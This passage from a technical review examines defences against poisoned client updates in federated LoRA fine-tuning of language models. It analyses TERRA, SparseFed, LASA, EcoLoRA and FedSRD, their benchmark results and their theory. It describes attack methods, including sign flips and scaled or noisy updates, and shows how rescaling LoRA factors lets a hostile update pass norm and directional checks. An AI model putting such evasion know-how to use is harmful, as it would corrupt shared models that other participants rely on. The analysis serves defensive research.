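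Memory and infrequent participation could also be obstacles. With 80 clients and 41.9 million adapter parameters, the running averages would occupy about 6.7 gigabytes at two bytes per value. If each client takes part in one round in eight, most of its running average will reflect an older model.

For devices with different capacities, the server could draw a random order of the coordinates instead of a fixed mask. A client at 5% density would send the first 5% of the list, and one at 50% would send the first half. All clients would then share the first 5%, and the server could immediately detect any client that sent coordinates out of order. This arrangement is untested, and it would also need a minimum number of senders or a shrinking rule because few clients would send the later coordinates.

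### Sparsification as a defence

Some researchers drop coordinates to protect the model rather than to save bandwidth. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. Each client clips its complete update and sends it to the server, which averages the clipped updates. The server then adds the values it held back in earlier rounds, applies only the k largest coordinates of the total to the model and stores the rest for later rounds.

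The defence assumes that an attacker with an unusual goal has to change different coordinates from the honest majority, and that these coordinates usually fall outside the top k. It also limits how far an early disturbance can spread as later training builds on it. Panda and colleagues bound the distance between the poisoned and the clean model at the end of training by

Λ(1 + cd)^Λ ρ without sparsification, and Λ(1 + 2ck)^Λ (ρ + 2γ) with it (for 2k below d).

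Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, c measures how strongly each gradient coordinate reacts to changes in the model, ρ limits the hostile contribution per round, and γ limits what the server holds back. If k is 1% of d, the multiplier of c in the base falls 50-fold. The researchers note that the bound may be loose.

SparseFed delays small changes but doesn't discard them. If hostile clients push a coordinate by 0.001 in every round and the top-k limit is 0.01, the stored total reaches the limit after ten rounds unless honest updates cancel it. The defence also depends on averaging over all clients, because mask-aware averaging would make a lone sender's value ten times larger in a ten-client round and much more likely to enter the top k.

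Panda and colleagues designed SparseFed against targeted attacks, which change the model's answers on chosen inputs. They report that it cut the success of such attacks on a handwriting dataset by over 97%. SparseFed did little against attacks on general accuracy when Xu and colleagues tested it with 25% hostile clients. Across eight attacks, CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged 53.7% with SparseFed, 53.1% with plain FedAvg, and 88.6% with LASA, Xu and colleagues' own method.

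LASA drops coordinates before averaging, and separately for each client:

1. The server receives complete updates and sets the smallest 30% of each client's coordinates to zero.
2. For each layer, it computes the norm of every client's update and the share of its nonzero values that are positive, which the researchers call positive direction purity.
3. It rejects a client's layer if either figure lies too many standard deviations from the median.
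4. It averages the accepted layers, with the dropped coordinates counted as zeros.

For a layer with values (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.1), three of the four nonzero values are positive, so the purity is 0.75. Negating the update changes it to 0.25. The measure needs no reference direction, but it ignores which coordinates are positive. The updates (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) point in opposite directions, but both have a purity of 0.5.

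The researchers also tested LASA's parts separately. The table gives average accuracy over three attacks on each of two image datasets.

| Stages used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparsification only | 71.40% |
| Norm filter only | 77.87% |
| Sign filter only | 83.05% |
| Both filters | 86.16% |
| Both filters and sparsification | 86.29% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the filters. This fits the theory, in which sparsification helps more when the dropped coordinates hold a larger share of the update's squared length. In a normally distributed update, the smallest 30% of the coordinates hold only about 1.5% of the squared length.

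LASA saves no upload bandwidth, because clients send all coordinates and the server drops some of them. Its first step would not change Thermo-FL's updates, since at least half of their coordinates are already zero. LASA's filters could still help, but the purity is undefined for a layer in which a client sent nothing, so the server would have to exclude that client from the comparison.

### How EcoLoRA and FedSRD choose and restore coordinates

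Methods designed only to save bandwidth also determine what a server can check. In EcoLoRA (Liu et al.), client i uploads segment (i + t) mod N in round t, where N is the number of segments, and the server averages each segment over the clients that uploaded it. In the paper's example with five clients and three segments, clients 0 and 3 upload the first segment, clients 1 and 4 the second, and client 2 alone the third. Client 2 is also alone in every later round, because no other client's number leaves the same remainder when divided by three. Over any three consecutive rounds, it alone determines each segment of the adapter once.

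Random sampling can also leave a segment with too few senders. If the server assigns five segments by permanent client number and draws ten of 80 clients, a given segment has exactly one sender in 27% of rounds and none in 9%. Renumbering the ten sampled clients each round would give every segment two senders. However, a median needs three senders to withstand one hostile client. With ten clients, that allows only three segments, so each client would upload a third of the adapter instead of a fifth.

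The fixed schedule lets the server reject a client that uploads the wrong segment. Within its segment, the client sends the coordinates with the largest magnitudes, and sends fewer as the training loss falls. The method also sets different densities for A and B, because Liu and colleagues found that B becomes much sparser than A during training. If the server knows the loss and the settings, it can work out how many coordinates to expect. The averaging formula divides by the total weight of the clients that uploaded the segment, so coordinates a client leaves out of its segment count as zeros, while clients assigned to other segments don't affect the average.

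The values are harder to check, because clients store what they did not send and add it to later updates. Suppose a coordinate changes by 0.004 each time a client trains, and the client sends only values above 0.01. It sends nothing the first two times and 0.012 the third. If the client takes part in one round in eight, that value combines training on three versions of the model over about 16 rounds. A norm filter may reject such an update as too large, and a directional check compares it with a reference for the current round. If the server clips the value, the client receives no notice and still deletes the full stored amount, so the clipped part is lost. A hostile client can also present a large value as accumulated change, since the server does not receive the stored values.

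How the server should fill a missing coordinate also depends on whether clients send updates or parameters. A zero leaves the model's value unchanged if they send updates, but erases a trained value if they send parameters. Liu and colleagues define their selection rule on the sum of the adapter's parameters and the stored remainder.

In FedSRD, the client alone chooses which entries to send, scoring each one by its size and by the row or column it multiplies. Yan and colleagues set a separate density for each matrix, so the client sends fewer entries when a few scores are much larger than the rest. With Llama 3.2-3B and four clients, combining this selection with a sparse download reduced traffic from 742 to 74 megabytes per client and round. The average score was 35.1, compared with 33.9 for FedAvg.

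In FedSRD, the server restores each client's update by adding the entries it received to the previous factors. It then multiplies each client's factors and takes a plain mean of the products. An unsent entry therefore keeps its old value in that client's copy, much as in zero-filling, and a change sent by one of four clients gets a quarter of the weight. The mean has no other protection against malicious clients, because FedSRD is designed for honest ones.

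A defence for FedSRD could recompute some of the scores. The score of an entry in B depends on the previous A, which the server has. The score of an entry in A depends on the client's newly trained B, but the server has received only part of that B, so it can only estimate the score. In either case, the server cannot confirm that the entries a client left out had lower scores than those it sent.

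## How well a combined defence works in tests

TERRA, the server-side defence in Thermo-FL, applies four stages in a fixed order: the norm filter, the directional check, coordinate clipping and mask-aware averaging. Each stage processes only what the earlier ones pass on. An update that the norm filter rejects therefore can't affect the clipping cap or the running average used as the next reference. However, if a filter rejects an honest update, no later stage can restore it.

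Shrestha and colleagues tested this combination in a simulation with 80 clients and on two small computers. They also give a convergence theorem, which requires a strong assumption about the filters.

### The simulation

The simulated clients trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers split the training data unevenly among the clients. Ten clients took part in each of the 25 rounds, so each client took part about three times on average.

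The tests covered each method without an attack and with 16 hostile clients under two kinds of corruption. Under sign flips, each hostile client reversed its update and tripled its length. Under mixed corruption, each hostile client used one of six attacks: a sign flip, random noise, scaling, a random mask, model replacement, or a small perturbation modelled on *A Little Is Enough*. The paper gives the scaling attack a factor of −3, which makes it identical to the sign flip.

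Each competing rule ran twice, once with complete adapter updates and once with top-k updates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after round 25, using the top-k runs for those rules.

| Method | GSM8K, no attack | GSM8K, sign flips | GSM8K, mixed | BoolQ, no attack | BoolQ, sign flips | BoolQ, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 32.90 | 26.69 | 29.57 | 69.39 | 63.46 | 62.63 |
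| Median | 34.19 | 30.10 | 30.71 | 69.36 | 66.91 | 66.15 |
| Krum | 30.43 | 18.57 | 30.63 | 68.20 | 67.25 | 60.06 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.22 | 32.83 | 31.39 | 69.24 | 69.11 | 68.06 |
| Bulyan | 30.93 | 30.93 | 28.81 | 69.27 | 67.92 | 67.80 |
| TERRA | 33.74 | 31.09 | 31.67 | 72.32 | 71.16 | 72.11 |

TERRA had the highest BoolQ score in all three settings, even compared with the rules that used complete updates. On GSM8K, Multi-Krum beat it twice, scoring 34.27% with complete updates and no attack, and 32.83% with top-k updates under sign flips. Under mixed corruption, the median with complete updates had the highest GSM8K score, 33.06%.

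Before fine-tuning, the model scored 27.44% on GSM8K and 62.88% on BoolQ. A server that rejected every update would keep those scores under any attack, so a useful defence has to beat them. Training with TERRA raised the GSM8K score by 6.3 points without an attack and by 3.7 points under sign flips, so TERRA preserved about 59% of the gain. On BoolQ, it preserved 88% under sign flips and 98% under mixed corruption. FedAvg with top-k updates ended with lower scores than the model had before fine-tuning on GSM8K under sign flips and on BoolQ under mixed corruption.

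### Which differences are larger than chance

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses √(p(1 − p)/N) for the standard error of a single score, where p is the share of N questions that the model answers correctly. With p = 0.32 and GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, this is 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.8 points, so it has to exceed about 3.6 points to be significant at the 95% level. BoolQ's public validation set has 3,270 questions. If the researchers used all of them, the standard error of a single score is 0.8 points, and a difference has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant.

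By this measure, TERRA's lead over FedAvg on GSM8K is significant under sign flips (4.4 points) but not under mixed corruption (2.1 points). TERRA does not differ significantly on GSM8K from the top-k versions of the median, Multi-Krum or Bulyan in any setting. The evidence is stronger on BoolQ, where TERRA leads FedAvg by 7.7 and 9.5 points under the two attacks, and leads the median and Bulyan by 3.2 to 6.0 points. Its lead over Multi-Krum is significant under mixed corruption (4.1 points) but not under sign flips (2.1 points).

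These thresholds could be lower if the researchers had published each method's individual answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the GSM8K threshold would fall from 3.6 to 2.5 points. However, the tests compare TERRA with 12 versions of competing rules in six settings. Even if all the methods were equally good, three or four of these 72 comparisons would pass a 95% test by chance.

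Sampling error also leaves out the variation between training runs. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across three random seeds when a similar small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was trained with LoRA. Other measurements are larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between LoRA runs was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances of about 12 to 18 (standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points) across five seeds on three language tasks.

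| Assumed variation between runs | GSM8K threshold | BoolQ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of 0.9 points | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Twice the sampling error | 8.0 | 5.0 |

TERRA's leads over FedAvg on BoolQ under attack are larger than even the figure in the last row. Its lead over FedAvg on GSM8K under sign flips is barely larger than the figure in the middle row and smaller than the one in the last. Its lead on BoolQ without an attack, 2.9 points over the next-best method, is smaller than the figure in the middle row.

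In federated training under attack, results also vary because the server draws different clients in each run. On average, 50 of the 250 updates in a run come from hostile clients, with a standard deviation of about six, so one run might contain 44 and another 56. Shrestha and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs, seeds or error bars. They also evaluated earlier checkpoints but compare methods only on the final ones, so a bad last round could lower a method's score.

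Krum's results suggest that this variation may be large. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance is then about 2 between two honest updates and about 1 + 9 = 10 between an honest update and a flipped and tripled one. Krum should therefore almost never choose a flipped update. But with complete updates, its GSM8K score fell from 24.11% without an attack to 10.16% under sign flips. Krum adopts a single client's update each round, which may make its results vary widely from run to run. Repeating the runs would test this.

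### Adding the stages one at a time

The researchers also tested partial versions of TERRA. The first row of the table is FedAvg with top-k updates, and each later row adds one stage to the row above.

| Version | GSM8K, no attack | GSM8K, sign flips | GSM8K, mixed | BoolQ, no attack | BoolQ, sign flips | BoolQ, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 32.90 | 26.69 | 29.57 | 69.39 | 63.46 | 62.63 |
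| Mask-aware averaging | 34.57 | 25.40 | 2.35 | 66.79 | 62.72 | 61.59 |
| With norm filter | 32.90 | 30.63 | 28.05 | 68.59 | 68.69 | 68.75 |
| With directional check | 27.67 | 25.40 | 28.96 | 68.23 | 70.52 | 70.98 |
| With clipping (full TERRA) | 33.74 | 31.09 | 31.67 | 72.32 | 71.16 | 72.11 |

Under mixed corruption, mask-aware averaging by itself scored 2.35% on GSM8K (31 of 1,319 answers correct), while FedAvg scored 29.57%. This is consistent with the extra influence that mask-aware averaging gives to a lone sender. The damage is less clear on BoolQ, where mask-aware averaging scored 61.59%, because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%.

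The norm filter accounts for most of the protection. It raised the GSM8K score from 2.35% to 28.05% under mixed corruption, and added 5 to 7 points on every other test under attack. This is expected, since the attacks mostly enlarge the update. The norm filter rejects a flipped update three times the usual length before the server checks its direction. A fairer test of the directional check would reverse an update without lengthening it.

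Adding the directional check cut the GSM8K score without an attack from 32.90% to 27.67%. This 5.2-point loss is larger than sampling error and erases almost all of the gain from fine-tuning, since the model scored 27.44% before fine-tuning. The check also lowered the GSM8K score by 5.2 points under sign flips, the attack it is meant to catch. It may have rejected honest clients whose data made their updates point in unusual directions. Testing this explanation would require the number of honest and hostile updates rejected in each round, but the paper reports only accuracy. On BoolQ, the check raised the scores under attack by about 2 points, which is close to the limit of sampling error.

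Clipping then restored the GSM8K score to 33.74%. This is hard to explain, because clipping comes after the check and can't bring back an update the check has rejected. But it can change the outcome of later checks, since the clipped average becomes part of the reference. If a few very large coordinates had dominated the reference, capping them might have allowed more of the honest clients to pass. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the recovery.

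A third possibility is that the last row replaces mask-aware averaging with an ordinary average as well as adding clipping, since it is unclear which average the full system used. The results give some reason to prefer the ordinary average. Without an attack, mask-aware averaging scored 2.6 points lower than FedAvg on BoolQ, and its 1.7-point lead on GSM8K is within sampling error. The improvement on BoolQ between the last two rows is also largest without an attack (4.1 points, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 under attack), which suggests that the final step improves training in general more than it blocks hostile clients.

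The full version of TERRA has the best or second-best score in every column. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that its four stages complement one another, but the evidence is clear only for the norm filter. The GSM8K results make it worth testing TERRA with the norm filter and clipping but no directional check. How that version would perform is unknown, because they added the stages in a single order and never removed one from the full system.

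### Conditions the competing rules could not meet

Bulyan tolerates only one hostile client among ten, but an average round contained two, so its scores reflect conditions outside its guarantee. A lower score than TERRA's is therefore weak evidence of how Bulyan would perform with enough clients. The researchers do not state which value of f, the assumed number of hostile clients, they gave the competing rules, although Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all depend on it.

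*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) is more open about the same difficulty. It tested Krum with two attackers among only four clients, which is outside the theorem's conditions, and it labels the result an empirical stress test. Agreement between the median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 adds no evidence because, as the paper also points out, the two rules are identical with four clients, where both average the two middle values.

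The small sample affects TERRA as well. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) trained an image model with 150 clients, of which 30 were hostile, the same share as in Thermo-FL. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours before taking a trimmed mean. Over 500 rounds, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Thermo-FL sampled ten but ran for only 25 rounds. With Thermo-FL's sampling, a run of 500 rounds would contain about 12 rounds without an honest majority, so the short test is weak evidence of how TERRA would perform in longer training.

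Thermo-FL's long local training probably helped every rule in the comparison. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the lasting error from hostile clients is proportional to

σ²/K + ζ²,

where K is the number of local steps, σ² measures the random noise in each gradient, and ζ² measures how much the clients' data differ. More steps average out the noise, provided that each step is small enough, but leave the second term unchanged. In their image experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. The simulated Thermo-FL clients ran 32 steps per round.

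### No attack designed for TERRA

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% tested only simple attacks such as sign flips and random noise. About half split data evenly among clients, and around 30% relied on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. Thermo-FL avoids the last two weaknesses by splitting data unevenly and using language tasks. One of its six attack methods, a perturbation based on *A Little Is Enough*, is designed to evade statistical defences. If hostile clients choose among the six with equal probability, a run contains about eight of these updates, and two appear together in only about one round in 24. The attack depends on several clients pushing in the same direction, so the mixture hardly tests the defence against it.

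None of the corruptions took TERRA's thresholds, reference or masks into account. Attacks tailored to a defence can defeat it, as tests of FLDetector show. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its history and removes clients that deviate too far. Khan and colleagues tested it with hostile clients that stayed close to the prediction. On a handwriting dataset, it missed every hostile client, whether they made up 5% or 20% of the total. On CIFAR-10 images with 20% hostile clients, it missed two-thirds of them and wrongly removed 17% of the honest ones. Just as FLDetector assumes that hostile updates look inconsistent, TERRA assumes that harmful updates are unusually long or point backwards. Nobody has published a test of TERRA against clients that avoid both.

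Other work on adapters has begun to test subtler attacks. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, hostile clients must keep their adapters close to the current global adapter. The defence uses a neural network trained to compare groups of updates and spot inconsistent relationships among them. The paper reports a modest 1.21% improvement in accuracy over existing defences, using Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on two text-classification datasets. These results are not directly comparable with Thermo-FL's because the tasks and attacks differ.

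A test can also be too hard because it assumes too many hostile clients. In a simulation with about 300,000 clients and a language task, Khan and colleagues found that a strong attack had no effect on a plain mean when fewer than 5% of the clients were hostile. To corrupt 20% of the clients, an attacker would need to control tens of thousands of devices in a phone network, but only two clinics in a consortium of ten. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) calls for tests with realistic attacker participation and uneven data, and for metrics that include how much a defence reduces ordinary performance.

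Thermo-FL measures that effect only by the accuracy of the global model. Khan and colleagues found that just 4% of the papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients. In their test of the trimmed mean on handwriting data, an attack reduced global accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most clients fell below 66%. Per-client results would be especially useful for TERRA because its directional check may repeatedly exclude the same honest clients.

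### The test on two devices

In the test on two Jetson boards, each board held half of GSM8K's training problems and trained an adapter for a compressed, 8-bit version of the same model over 200 rounds. One test simulated a hostile client by reversing its updates and multiplying them by ten. Another added random noise to updates in transit to simulate network tampering.

| Method | No attack | Scaled sign flips | Noise in transit |
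|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Thermo-FL without TERRA | not reported | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Thermo-FL with TERRA | 24.64% | 21.40% | 18.65% |

FedAvg collapsed because the attack turned the average update into a large step in the wrong direction in every round. If both clients computed the same update u and the attacker sent −10u instead, the average would be (u − 10u)/2 = −4.5u. TERRA prevented a total failure, scoring 21.40% against 0% for FedAvg. The difference is about 280 correct answers, far more than random variation could plausibly explain.

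It is less clear how much useful training TERRA preserved. The paper gives no score for the compressed model before fine-tuning, and all three TERRA scores are below the 27.44% that the uncompressed model scored without training. A server that rejected both clients' updates in every round might have scored as well as TERRA. The test can therefore show that TERRA limited the damage, but not that the model kept learning under attack.

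One hostile client out of two also leaves no honest majority. If the two updates conflict, the server can't tell from their values alone which one to trust, so it needs other evidence. TERRA gets this evidence from earlier rounds, and possibly from the way its software computes a median of two norms. The attack also made the hostile update ten times longer than an honest one, a clue that a reversed update of ordinary length would not have given. The researchers did not test such an update on the boards.

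A different stage of TERRA probably provided the protection in the noise test. The added noise had the same standard deviation as the update, so the noisy update would be about 1.4 times as long as the original and have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to it. If both clients' updates were noisy, neither filter would be likely to reject them. Clipping would then be the most likely source of protection, but the researchers did not run partial versions of TERRA on the boards.

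Shrestha and colleagues present the two-board experiment as a prototype rather than a large-scale test of robustness. The prototype ran successfully from start to finish, and the boards stayed near 50°C, about 4 or 5 degrees cooler than with FedAvg for much of the training.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem in the appendix of Thermo-FL says that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. Let J be the training loss over all clients and ∇J its gradient, which points uphill. Let G be TERRA's output divided by −η, where η is the learning rate, so that the server moves the adapter by −ηG. The main assumption is

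E⟨∇J, G⟩ ≥ αρ_min‖∇J‖² − e.

Here E denotes an average over the randomness in training, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and ρ_min is the lowest density a client may use. The term e combines the errors from frozen layers, filtering and any remaining corruption. If e is small, the inequality means that the filtered update already points in a direction that usefully reduces the loss. A second assumption limits the average squared length of G.

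The rest of the proof is standard. For a smooth loss and a small enough step, one round lowers J by about η⟨∇J, G⟩, so the assumption directly supplies the progress that the theorem needs. Adding up the rounds shows that the average squared gradient shrinks until it reaches a floor. Part of that floor is

2e/(αρ_min).

This equals 40e/α at the simulation's minimum density of 5%, and 200e/α on the boards, where the minimum was 1%. A small remaining error can therefore leave the model far from a flat region, and the theorem gives no way to calculate e from the number of hostile clients.

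Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not unconditionally guarantee convergence under arbitrary attacks, but they argue that TERRA's filters and clipping make its assumptions reasonable. However, limiting the size of hostile contributions does not establish that the combined update points in a direction that reduces the loss, which is what an attacker would try to prevent. The proof also treats each client's update as one gradient step, while the clients ran many steps with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate.

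The theorem of Allouah and colleagues starts from a weaker position for the attacker to exploit. It requires a rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ, which limits the squared error to κ times the honest spread. Researchers have proved this property for rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. TERRA does not have it, as a small example shows. Suppose nine honest clients send (1, 1), one hostile client sends (1, −1), and the reference points along (1, 1):

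1. All ten updates have the same length, so they pass the norm filter.
2. The hostile update is perpendicular to the reference. Its cosine is 0, above the threshold of −0.05.
3. Every coordinate has magnitude 1, so clipping changes nothing.
4. With equal weights, the average is (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 1).

The honest updates are identical, so their spread is zero and any finite κ requires zero error, but TERRA's squared error is 0.04. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 would all return (1, 1). The error in this example is small, and real honest updates are never identical, so TERRA may still outperform those rules in practice, as it did on BoolQ. The case for TERRA depends on such experiments because the existing theorem assumes the protection that a robustness proof would have to establish.

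## Why checking the two LoRA factors separately is not enough

TERRA and most of the other rules treat an adapter as one vector containing the entries of B and A. But the model uses only the product BA, so a server that measures the factors does not directly measure how much the model changes. Averaging the factors separately also introduces an error, even when every client is honest.

### Different factors, same model

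Let R be any invertible r × r matrix. Replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged:

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA.

Honest clients start each round from the same factors and change them gradually, so their factors stay roughly comparable. A hostile client can send any factors, so it can choose R freely.

At rank 1, R is a single number c. Suppose the adapter modifies a 2 × 2 matrix, the scale α/r is 1, and the server sends out B = (2, 0), written as a column, and A = (2, 0). A client trains both factors to (2, 1). The product had rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) and now has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The effective update therefore has rows (0, 2) and (2, 1), and its norm is 3. The client could send the same model in other forms:

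| Factors sent | Change in B, then A | Norm of this change | Cosine with the first row | Norm of effective update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (2, 1), A = (2, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3 |
| c = 2: B = (4, 2), A = (1, 0.5) | (2, 2, −1, 0.5) | 3.04 | 0.58 | 3 |
| c = −1: B = (−2, −1), A = (−2, −1) | (−4, −1, −4, −1) | 5.83 | −0.24 | 3 |

If the first row were the reference, TERRA's directional check would reject the third row, although both give exactly the same model.

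Changes of the same size to the factors can also affect the model very differently. From the same starting point, the changes (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) all have a norm of 1.41, but their effective updates have norms of 1, 3 and 5. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning, in which the factors pass separate checks but their product is harmful.

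### The product of averages is not the average of products

Suppose each factor is a single number. Client 1 sends B = 3 and A = 1, and client 2 sends B = 1 and A = 3. Both products are 3, so their average is 3. But if the server averages the factors first, it gets B = 2 and A = 2, whose product is 4.

For any number of equally weighted clients, with B̄ and Ā as the averaged factors,

mean(B_i A_i) = B̄Ā + mean[(B_i − B̄)(A_i − Ā)].

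The last term is the averaging error, which is [(1)(−1) + (−1)(1)]/2 = −1 in the example. It vanishes if all clients have the same A or the same B, and it tends to grow as their data differ more. *Two-Stage Wireless Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Sparsified Orthogonal Updates* (Kim and Choi, 2025) measured this term while training an image model on CIFAR-100. As the clients' data became more similar, the term shrank and accuracy rose. Differences between clients' data also harm training in other ways, so the result does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from the averaging error.

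The choice of R causes a further problem, which Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, distinguish from the averaging error. If one client sends the first row of the table above and another sends the third, their models are identical, but their averaged factors are zero, so the server would delete the adapter. If the second client had chosen a different R, the result would have been different, even though neither client's model had changed.

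### What this does to filters and clipping

A norm limit on the factors does limit the effective update, but only loosely. Write ΔB and ΔA for a client's changes to the factors. The change in the product is

ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA.

If neither ΔB nor ΔA has a norm above C, the norm of this change is at most C(‖A‖ + ‖B‖) + C², so a norm filter on the factors allows larger changes as the norms of A and B grow. In the rank-1 example with C = 1, the bound is 5, and one of the three changes reaches it. If training later increased the norms of both factors from 2 to 10, the same filter would allow an effective update of norm 21.

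Shortening the change to the factors can enlarge the effective update, which violates clipping's assumption that a shorter update has less effect. Halving the change in the third row of the table gives B = (0, −0.5) and A = (0, −0.5). The effective update then has rows (−4, 0) and (0, 0.25) and a norm of 4.0, compared with 3 before clipping. It is also almost perpendicular to the original effective update, because it mostly erases what the adapter had already learned. Clipping single coordinates has the same weakness, since the choice of R determines which entries exceed the cap.

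### Measuring the effective update cheaply

The server can avoid most of these problems by checking the effective update, which is the product of the two factors. Building the full product for every client would take a lot of computation, but norms, cosines and distances need only inner products, which the server can compute from r × r matrices.

Write p_ij for the inner product of B_iA_i and B_jA_j. This equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the first matrix transposed times the second. Moving the first matrix in a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged, so

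p_ij = tr(A_iᵀ B_iᵀ B_j A_j) = tr(B_iᵀB_j · A_jA_iᵀ).

Both B_iᵀB_j and A_jA_iᵀ are r × r. The server can equally multiply the matching entries of B_iᵀB_j and A_iA_jᵀ and add them up.

Now let index 0 stand for the adapter that the server sent out. Client i's effective update is E_i = (α/r)(B_iA_i − B_0A_0), so

⟨E_i, E_j⟩ = (α/r)² (p_ij − p_i0 − p_0j + p_00).

In the rank-1 example, the client's squared norm is 25 − 16 − 16 + 16 = 9, which gives the correct norm of 3. All three rows of the table give this result, because every term depends only on the products.

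For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, building one full product takes about 268 million multiplications, while one inner product takes about 2.1 million. To compare ten clients and the global adapter, the server needs 66 inner products, or about 138 million multiplications, roughly half as many as building one full product. The server repeats this for each adapted matrix and adds the results.

These numbers are enough for several of the defences:

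- The norm filter uses ⟨E_i, E_i⟩, the squared norm.
- Krum uses ⟨E_i, E_i⟩ − 2⟨E_i, E_j⟩ + ⟨E_j, E_j⟩, the squared distance between two clients.
- The directional check uses inner products with past global updates. The server has to keep the earlier global adapters, which would take 2.1 gigabytes after 25 rounds for an 84-megabyte adapter.

When an update is small compared with the adapter, the formula subtracts large, nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors may dominate. The server can avoid this subtraction by writing the change in the product as ΔB_i·A_i + B_0·ΔA_i, which is exact. The small matrices then have 2r rows and columns.

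The server has to build the full products to apply the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean or coordinate clipping, because these rules operate on individual entries of the effective update. Their output generally no longer fits into a rank-r adapter. Krum's output does fit, because Krum adopts one client's adapter unchanged. Any rule that averages several clients still needs a way to combine their products, because checking the products and then averaging the raw factors would bring back the earlier errors.

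### Dropping entries from each factor

Sparse updates distort the product further, because an entry of B affects the product only through the row of A that it multiplies. For example, if B in a rank-2 adapter has columns (0.2, 0) and (0, 3), and A has rows (20, 0) and (0, 0.1), the product has 4 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If the client keeps the two largest entries and the server replaces the rest with zeros, only the 20 in A and the 3 in B remain. They belong to different components, so the product is zero. Keeping 0.2 and 20 instead would preserve 99.4% of the product's squared length. FedSRD's scoring method would select that pair.

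Leaving out entries usually does less damage when clients send updates instead of parameters. The terms ΔB·A and B·ΔA lose only the contributions of the entries that the client left out. But a contribution to ΔB·ΔA survives only if the client sends both of the entries being multiplied. If each is sent independently with a probability of 5%, both are sent in only 0.25% of cases.

Kim and Choi's remedy, SOFT, adds a penalty during training that makes the columns of B nearly perpendicular to one another, and likewise the rows of A. The small matrices BᵀB and AAᵀ are then nearly diagonal, and the squared norm of the product reduces to

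‖BA‖² ≈ Σ ‖column a of B‖² · ‖row a of A‖².

Each term measures the importance of one component, and the client divides its upload among the components in proportion to their terms. In the example, the terms are 16 and 0.09, so nearly all of the upload goes to the first component. Doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A leaves that component's term unchanged.

When half the entries were sent, SOFT was more accurate than selection by magnitude on CIFAR-100 and on AG News, a set of news articles. But selection by magnitude sometimes works, as Kuo and colleagues showed. *Wireless Federated Multi-Task LLM Fine-Tuning via Sparse-and-Orthogonal LoRA* (2026) takes a simpler approach and masks only B. Each entry left out of B then removes one contribution to one row of the product and leaves the other contributions intact.

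A server can add the sparse factors it receives to the old factors and measure the resulting effective update, but it cannot easily combine this with mask-aware averaging. Each entry of the product mixes values from a whole row of B and a whole column of A. A client sends only some of these values, so the product has no clear mask. TERRA's average over senders therefore works only on the factors, where the averaging error arises.

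### Training one factor at a time

The averaging error disappears if all clients share the same A and train only B. FFA-LoRA does this by freezing A at its random starting values. It also suits private training, because adding noise only to B avoids the product of two noise terms that appears when both factors are noisy.

Freezing A also makes hostile updates easier to check, although that was not its purpose. If the rows of A are linearly independent, only one B gives any particular product, so a client can no longer choose R. If those rows were also perpendicular and equally long, the norm of B's update would be a fixed multiple of the effective norm, and the cosines between clients' updates to B would equal those between their effective updates. A random A comes close, since two random rows with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Ordinary norm and directional checks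 on B would then closely approximate the same checks on the effective update.

Freezing A makes the adapter less flexible. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, trained Llama 3.2-3B with three clients and averaged their adapters once. Across eight commonsense tasks, freezing A scored 77.35%, while training and averaging both factors scored 83.57%. In this test, the lost flexibility reduced accuracy far more than removing the averaging error improved it. The loss may be smaller in other settings, because FFA-LoRA can match ordinary averaging when the adapter has enough trainable parameters and a higher learning rate.

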